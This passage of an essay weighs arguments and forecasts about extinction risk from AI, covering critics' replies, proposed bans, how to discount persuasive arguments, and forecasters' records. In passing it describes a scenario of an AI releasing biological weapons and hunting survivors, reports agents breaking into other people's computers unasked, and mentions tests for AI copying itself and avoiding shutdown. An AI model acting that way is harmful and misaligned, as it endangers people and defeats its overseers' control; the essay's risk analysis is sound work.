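The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered the next day in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted him as a witness to what people at the companies think, but doubted that those people's technical skill made them experts on war or on how the wider world works. He argued that even if a superintelligence wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it could kill every human, which Coxon had not done.

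This is a fair objection to the estimate for extinction. It is weaker against the case for precautions, because an AI that killed a tenth of humanity would cause as many deaths as a 10% chance of extinction would on average. Marcus also thinks that talk of doom has made matters worse by attracting billions in investment to the leading companies. If he is right, warnings, like some other measures, can create a risk of their own, but he doesn't show that investors would have spent less without them.

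In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) thinks critics should challenge the framing rather than the probability. Ball says the AI industry has taught the public to see its products as the dangerous work of geniuses. That is a reason to ask for more evidence than the developers' word, but a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. Ball's explanation also doesn't fit Coxon well, since he gave up his career in the industry.

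People used the warnings to support very different actions. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* that Coxon himself wanted more coordination between companies and didn't want safety decisions left to them. *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (Reuters, 2026) reported that, within days, a growing number of American lawmakers were calling for new rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

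Steps like coordination between companies require so little sacrifice that a 1% risk would easily justify them if they worked, so it hardly matters whether Hubinger's figure is ten times too high. The case for some regulation doesn't depend on the risk of extinction. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reported in October that Marcus considered self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks inadequate.

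Two weeks after the resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers proposed the far more drastic step of permanently banning superintelligence and creating a Cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) linked the bill to worries about rogue agents and reported that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison.

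A 10% risk would be more than enough to justify a measure this severe, if the measure removed much of the risk. An American ban might not remove much of it, because developers in other countries could carry on, so its supporters need either a treaty or a reason to think others would follow. They also need a reason for making the ban permanent. Hubinger's concern was that nobody has a plan for alignment *yet*, which supports a ban that lasts until someone has one.

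## When to distrust a persuasive argument

An argument for permanently banning superintelligence, or for dismissing worry about it as absurd, can contain a mistake that most readers won't find. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made for 1,943 conclusions. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. A listener could check every sentence of such an argument and still miss a false premise because it was unstated.

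A reader who finds no flaw in an argument may still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. It is hard to know how much to doubt it, because someone who dismissed every strange argument would never learn anything surprising.

### Visitors in robes

In his Idle Words talk, Cegłowski asks the audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years and humanity must prepare. After an hour, they have answered every question. The inside view judges a claim by the details of its argument, so a listener who takes it should now believe them. But someone taking the outside view would notice their robes, beads and remote compound and think of cults.

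Cegłowski thinks the outside view should make people hesitate about superintelligence, because the idea comes with a godlike being, a looming deadline and appeals for money. He also distrusts anyone who is sure of a preposterous conclusion reached through a long chain of abstract reasoning. But that objection hardly favours either side, since Koçak and colleagues found that pessimistic conclusions about AI rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47.

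MIRI replied in 2017 that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost their money. Mocking a clown works equally well whether he says two and two make four or five, so the mockery can't show whether he is right. MIRI also imagines the plant breeder Norman Borlaug predicting that he would save a billion lives. Almost nobody who made that prediction would be right, so a critic relying on the outside view would have dismissed him.

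Doubting Borlaug would have been reasonable before looking at his wheat, but much less so afterwards. MIRI accepts that appearances are useful evidence at first, but says a good argument "screens off" this evidence, meaning that appearances add very little once a listener has heard and judged the argument. This is right only for a listener who can tell good arguments on the subject from bad ones, and Cegłowski says nonsense would convince him just as easily. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about fringe theories, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

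The people giving warnings also look less like a cult than they did in 2016. They now include a Fields medallist, dozens of mathematicians from the Royal Society and the head of a leading AI company, though they could all be wrong.

### Being too easy to convince

Cegłowski recognized his own experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex. When he was young, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and thought Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. This ended when Alexander read other cranks, who were just as convincing but contradicted one another. Noah's Flood, for example, can't be a folk memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history at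 all, so he now sides with the professors and refuses to let anyone talk him out of it.

Like Moore, Alexander rejects an argument without saying which premise is false. But Moore was more certain that he had eaten breakfast than he was of any premise, whereas Alexander doesn't trust his own judgement of the subject. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he can't judge whether an argument is true by how convincing it sounds.

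He applies this only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also admits a drawback. People who never learn to hold back are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong.

A reader can run Alexander's test on AI by reading the best case for catastrophe and then the best case against it. If both seem obviously right, neither impression is worth much. Alexander then adopted the experts' view, but the reader can't do that here because AI experts don't share one. Their estimates in the 2022 forecasting tournament differed widely.

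### Extraordinary claims

Probability theory supports a version of the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. How far a convincing argument should move someone depends on how likely they thought the claim was before hearing it, and on how much more likely they would be to encounter such an argument if the claim were true than if it were false.

| How much likelier, if the claim is true | New credence, starting from 1% | New credence, starting from 20% |
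|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 1% | 20% |
| 3 times | 3% | 43% |
| 10 times | 9% | 71% |
| 100 times | 50% | 96% |

Alexander says he finds true and false arguments about ancient history about equally convincing. MIRI thinks careful people can do much better at telling them apart, and says an argument is useful if it is more likely to persuade when its conclusion is true. Both could be right, since a physicist reading about physics can judge arguments better than a teenager reading Velikovsky.

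The columns show why a strange claim needs better support. An argument that makes one person fairly confident leaves another, who started at 1%, still thinking the claim is probably false. But the slogan doesn't settle which column to start in. The record of past inventions suggests a low figure, but a future in which people spend centuries controlling something far more capable than themselves would be extraordinary too. MIRI similarly argues that the idea that we live at a turning point in history deserves a low starting credence, but that some people did live through the changes brought by agriculture and industry.

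### One chain or several perspectives

Karnofsky, who years later calculated how many copies of an AI could run at once, wrote about this problem in 2014 for GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-founded. *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* contrasts two ways of reaching a decision. A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each question, joins the guesses into one chain of reasoning and accepts the conclusion, whatever it is. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar plans, and limits how much any very uncertain perspective can count.

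Karnofsky's example is a choice between a charity that vaccinates children and one whose research might help people to colonise space. A sequence thinker cuts the estimate for space research by 95% because the calculation is speculative. They then cut what remains by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and by 95% because such charities have a worse record. That leaves one part in 8,000 of the original estimate. They also cut the vaccine estimate to a quarter. But if space research looked a million times better at first, it still looks 500 times better after these corrections. A cluster thinker would treat the space calculation as one uncertain point in favour of that charity, and would probably choose the vaccines.

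One missing or badly estimated step can ruin a chain of reasoning, and Karnofsky doubts that people can correct for this while reasoning through it. A drunk man who has thought of an excellent reason to jump off a roof should stay where he is rather than try to work out how much to discount the reason, because he would be using the same impaired judgement. Karnofsky calls this sort of caution "regression to normality", which means that the stranger an action is, the more solid the case for it has to be.

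This rule is for making decisions, and Karnofsky says explicitly that it doesn't settle what to believe. Someone could think an argument for catastrophe is probably right, support safety research because it looks sensible from most perspectives, and still refuse to support a war to enforce a ban on AI, because the only case for the war is that one long argument.

Karnofsky thinks most people regress to normality far too much, and that the world needs more sequence thinking because it produces ideas that conventional wisdom would suppress. He admits to having dismissed some good ideas, including warnings about global catastrophic risks, which he thought were naive chains of logic until he learned how much work had gone into them. GiveWell recommends persuading a cluster thinker by strengthening the evidence even for steps that both sides already accept, or by finding an unrelated argument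 for the same conclusion.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Holding back can also take the form of a calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were thinking about reports that put a tiny probability on some disaster, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. Such a report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is right*. A reader also has to allow for the chance that it is wrong. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is right:

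P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the disaster will happen. For that reader, the probability of disaster is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility that the report is flawed.

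Serious mistakes are common enough in published research to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also mention a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Arguments about superintelligence rely on much less settled theory than most of those papers, so a reader might reasonably put the chance of a serious flaw far higher.

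Suppose an argument implies a 90% chance of catastrophe. A reader finds no flaw in it but thinks it has only a 30% chance of being right, and would put the risk at 1% if it is wrong. The reader's overall estimate should then be 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.01 × 0.7, or about 28%, which is far below 90% but still high enough to worry about.

The same formula applies to reassuring arguments:

| Risk if the argument is right | Trust in the argument | Risk if it is wrong | Overall risk |
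|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 1% | 28% |
| 90% | 30% | 20% | 41% |
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% | 2.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% | 0.6% |

A reader might be 95% sure of an argument that puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1%, but think the risk is 10% if the argument is wrong. That reader should put the risk at about 0.6%, six times the figure the argument implies. Ord and colleagues point out that the chance of a flawed argument can more easily shift an estimate by a large factor when the estimate is very low than when it is middling, and that very high estimates have the same weakness. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% must either be about 95% sure of their argument or expect a catastrophe even if the argument is wrong.

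People easily forget to consider how likely a conclusion would be if the argument for it were wrong. This matters a great deal, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Refuting one argument for catastrophe returns readers to the probability they would assign without it, which need not be close to zero.

A second argument strengthens the case if it could be right when the first is wrong. If a reader gives each of two independent arguments a 30% chance of being right, the chance that both fail is 49%. With the other figures from the top row, adding the second argument raises the overall risk estimate from 28% to 46%. The arguments about scheming AIs and gradual disempowerment are partly independent, but both assume that AI will become able to do most human work, so both could fail for the same reason.

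### Pinker, Alexander and Gowers

In the autumn of 2026, Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and sent his objections in an open letter. One objection was that intelligence isn't a single quantity that people can extrapolate from animals to humans to superintelligence. He argued that any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

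Alexander answered partly by reviewing Pinker's past doubts about AI. Since 2019, Pinker had doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022, models couldn't reliably add one trophy to the two already on a table, and Pinker guessed that larger models wouldn't overcome such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily. In 2023, Pinker said that AIs couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander also cited research which found that mental abilities are correlated in rats and primates, much as they are in people. He said AI systems show the same pattern, since those that translate best also write the best sonnets.

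This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence can't keep growing in all areas, but a weak one to Pinker's point about experiments, which affects how quickly a superintelligence could invent a weapon. Pinker's failed predictions are a good reason to distrust his instincts about the next model's capabilities, but they provide little evidence about its goals.

Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* He opened with the ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. He noted that the forecasters had considered 2027 the most likely year and that it was about six weeks away. He also noted that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three.

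Alexander's one-in-five estimate covers every way AI might kill everyone, so the failure of one scenario would barely reduce it. Any scenario this detailed is nearly certain to be wrong somewhere, which makes it easy to make fun of. Even in this one, people survive for three years after AI takes off in 2027.

Timothy Gowers had more or less agreed with Pinker. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, which never appeared. His main objection was that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. In October 2026 Gowers described this and his other objections as part of the bottom layer of the debate, which contains the points that occur to people when they first think about it. The next layer is the standard replies, the one above that is the replies to those, and so on. He finds it disheartening when people who deny climate change repeat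 a point when anyone could find the answer on Google in two seconds, and he realised he had been doing something similar. He now wants more people to take the risk seriously, but he is still far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of it.

Anyone with a quick objection should look up the reply, though the reply may not be a good one, as Alexander found with Velikovsky. Climate scientists can often answer an objection with a measurement, while the reply to Gowers's objection is largely more argument. Yudkowsky has also been having this conversation for over twenty years, so a newcomer may lose to him mainly because he is well prepared.

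### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

If good arguments are reliably more persuasive than bad ones, people who study both sides for long enough should move closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring two opposing groups closer in this way in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 very unlikely, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were seriously worried about one. Over eight weeks, both groups read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried expert spent 31.

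The sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worriers' median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap, because each side could summarise the other's case well. Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worriers 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about four later steps:

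- how long AI would then take to become far better than people at everything
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Much of this disagreement is about speed. The worriers' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a major fall in population or well-being, the sceptics said 30% and the worriers 40%. A reader who cites the sceptics' 0.12% as proof that the whole argument is silly has therefore misread the sceptics, many of whom considered their own figures worryingly high.

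The worriers also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader of the results suggested that they have little choice, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. Another thought that an argument is probably not good enough to rely on if it fails to persuade people with excellent forecasting records.

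That is a fair worry, but the institute had chosen these people because they disagreed strongly, so a superforecaster who already accepted the arguments wouldn't have qualified as a sceptic. Although the superforecasters also failed to bring the worriers close to their own view, that doesn't make the sceptical case worthless.

### What could count against the pessimists

Idle Words also complains that AI risk is "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test with the technology of 2016. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing its predictions was "a huge problem", but answered that people have to rely more on theory when an experiment could be fatal, as aircraft designers do before they send up a test pilot.

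The prediction of extinction is especially hard to test. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it came true, and a few safe years barely favour the sceptics. Suppose the worriers' 20% covers the years from 2023 to 2100, with the risk spread evenly across them. If nothing has happened by 2030, they should still put the remaining risk at about 18.5%.

The intermediate steps are easier to check. Participants in the collaboration searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics would be more worried if the answer was yes, and pessimists would be less worried if it was no, so evidence could count against the pessimists' view. But the Forecasting Research Institute expected the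 answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, because they disagree mostly about what happens after 2030.

The attack by OpenAI's agents provides some of the evidence the sceptics had asked for. AI systems did real damage that nobody had requested, which until then had been mostly a theoretical prediction. The evidence is only partial because breaking into other people's computers still falls short of resisting shutdown.

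### Who has been right so far

The institute has also begun to mark the forecasts from its 2022 tournament. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four were about what AI would be able to do, and in each case both groups had thought the actual result unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
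|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts continued to underestimate AI progress. AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* reports that the institute's later panel of AI experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or significantly help solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2030. An OpenAI model solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts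 also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The company heads' forecasts for the next six months would have been fairly accurate if read as forecasts for the next six to eighteen months.

There are exceptions, in which forecasts overestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* discusses a benchmark on which forecasters expected slightly too much. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the speed predicted in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario was too fast, but much closer than most sceptics' predictions.

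Over a longer period, people who expected drastic change have a worse record. In 1965 Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century. As a young man, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, to kill everyone within about a decade. That mistake deserves more weight than most youthful ones because it closely resembles what he predicts now. It is evidence that he can be very confident of a disaster that doesn't happen, though it doesn't refute his present argument, which concerns a different technology and has had far more scrutiny.

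Most of these results concern capability. Anyone who dismissed the risk because they thought AI would never become very capable, or not for centuries, now has a much weaker case. The results don't show what goals a very capable AI would have, whether it could kill everyone, or whether people would stop it.

They also don't show whose judgement to trust on those questions. The superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as nuclear weapons and green energy. Both groups were too hopeful about clean hydrogen and about removing carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people had been and how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

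Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens will help less than people might hope in deciding which forecast to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) puts experts' estimate of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, and contrasts this with Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. If, for comparison, both forecasts are treated as covering the same disaster up to 2050, the experts give a 98% chance of no disaster and Amodei gives 75%, a ratio of only 1.3 to 1. Someone who trusted the two estimates equally today should therefore favour the experts by just 57% to 43% if 2050 arrives without a disaster.
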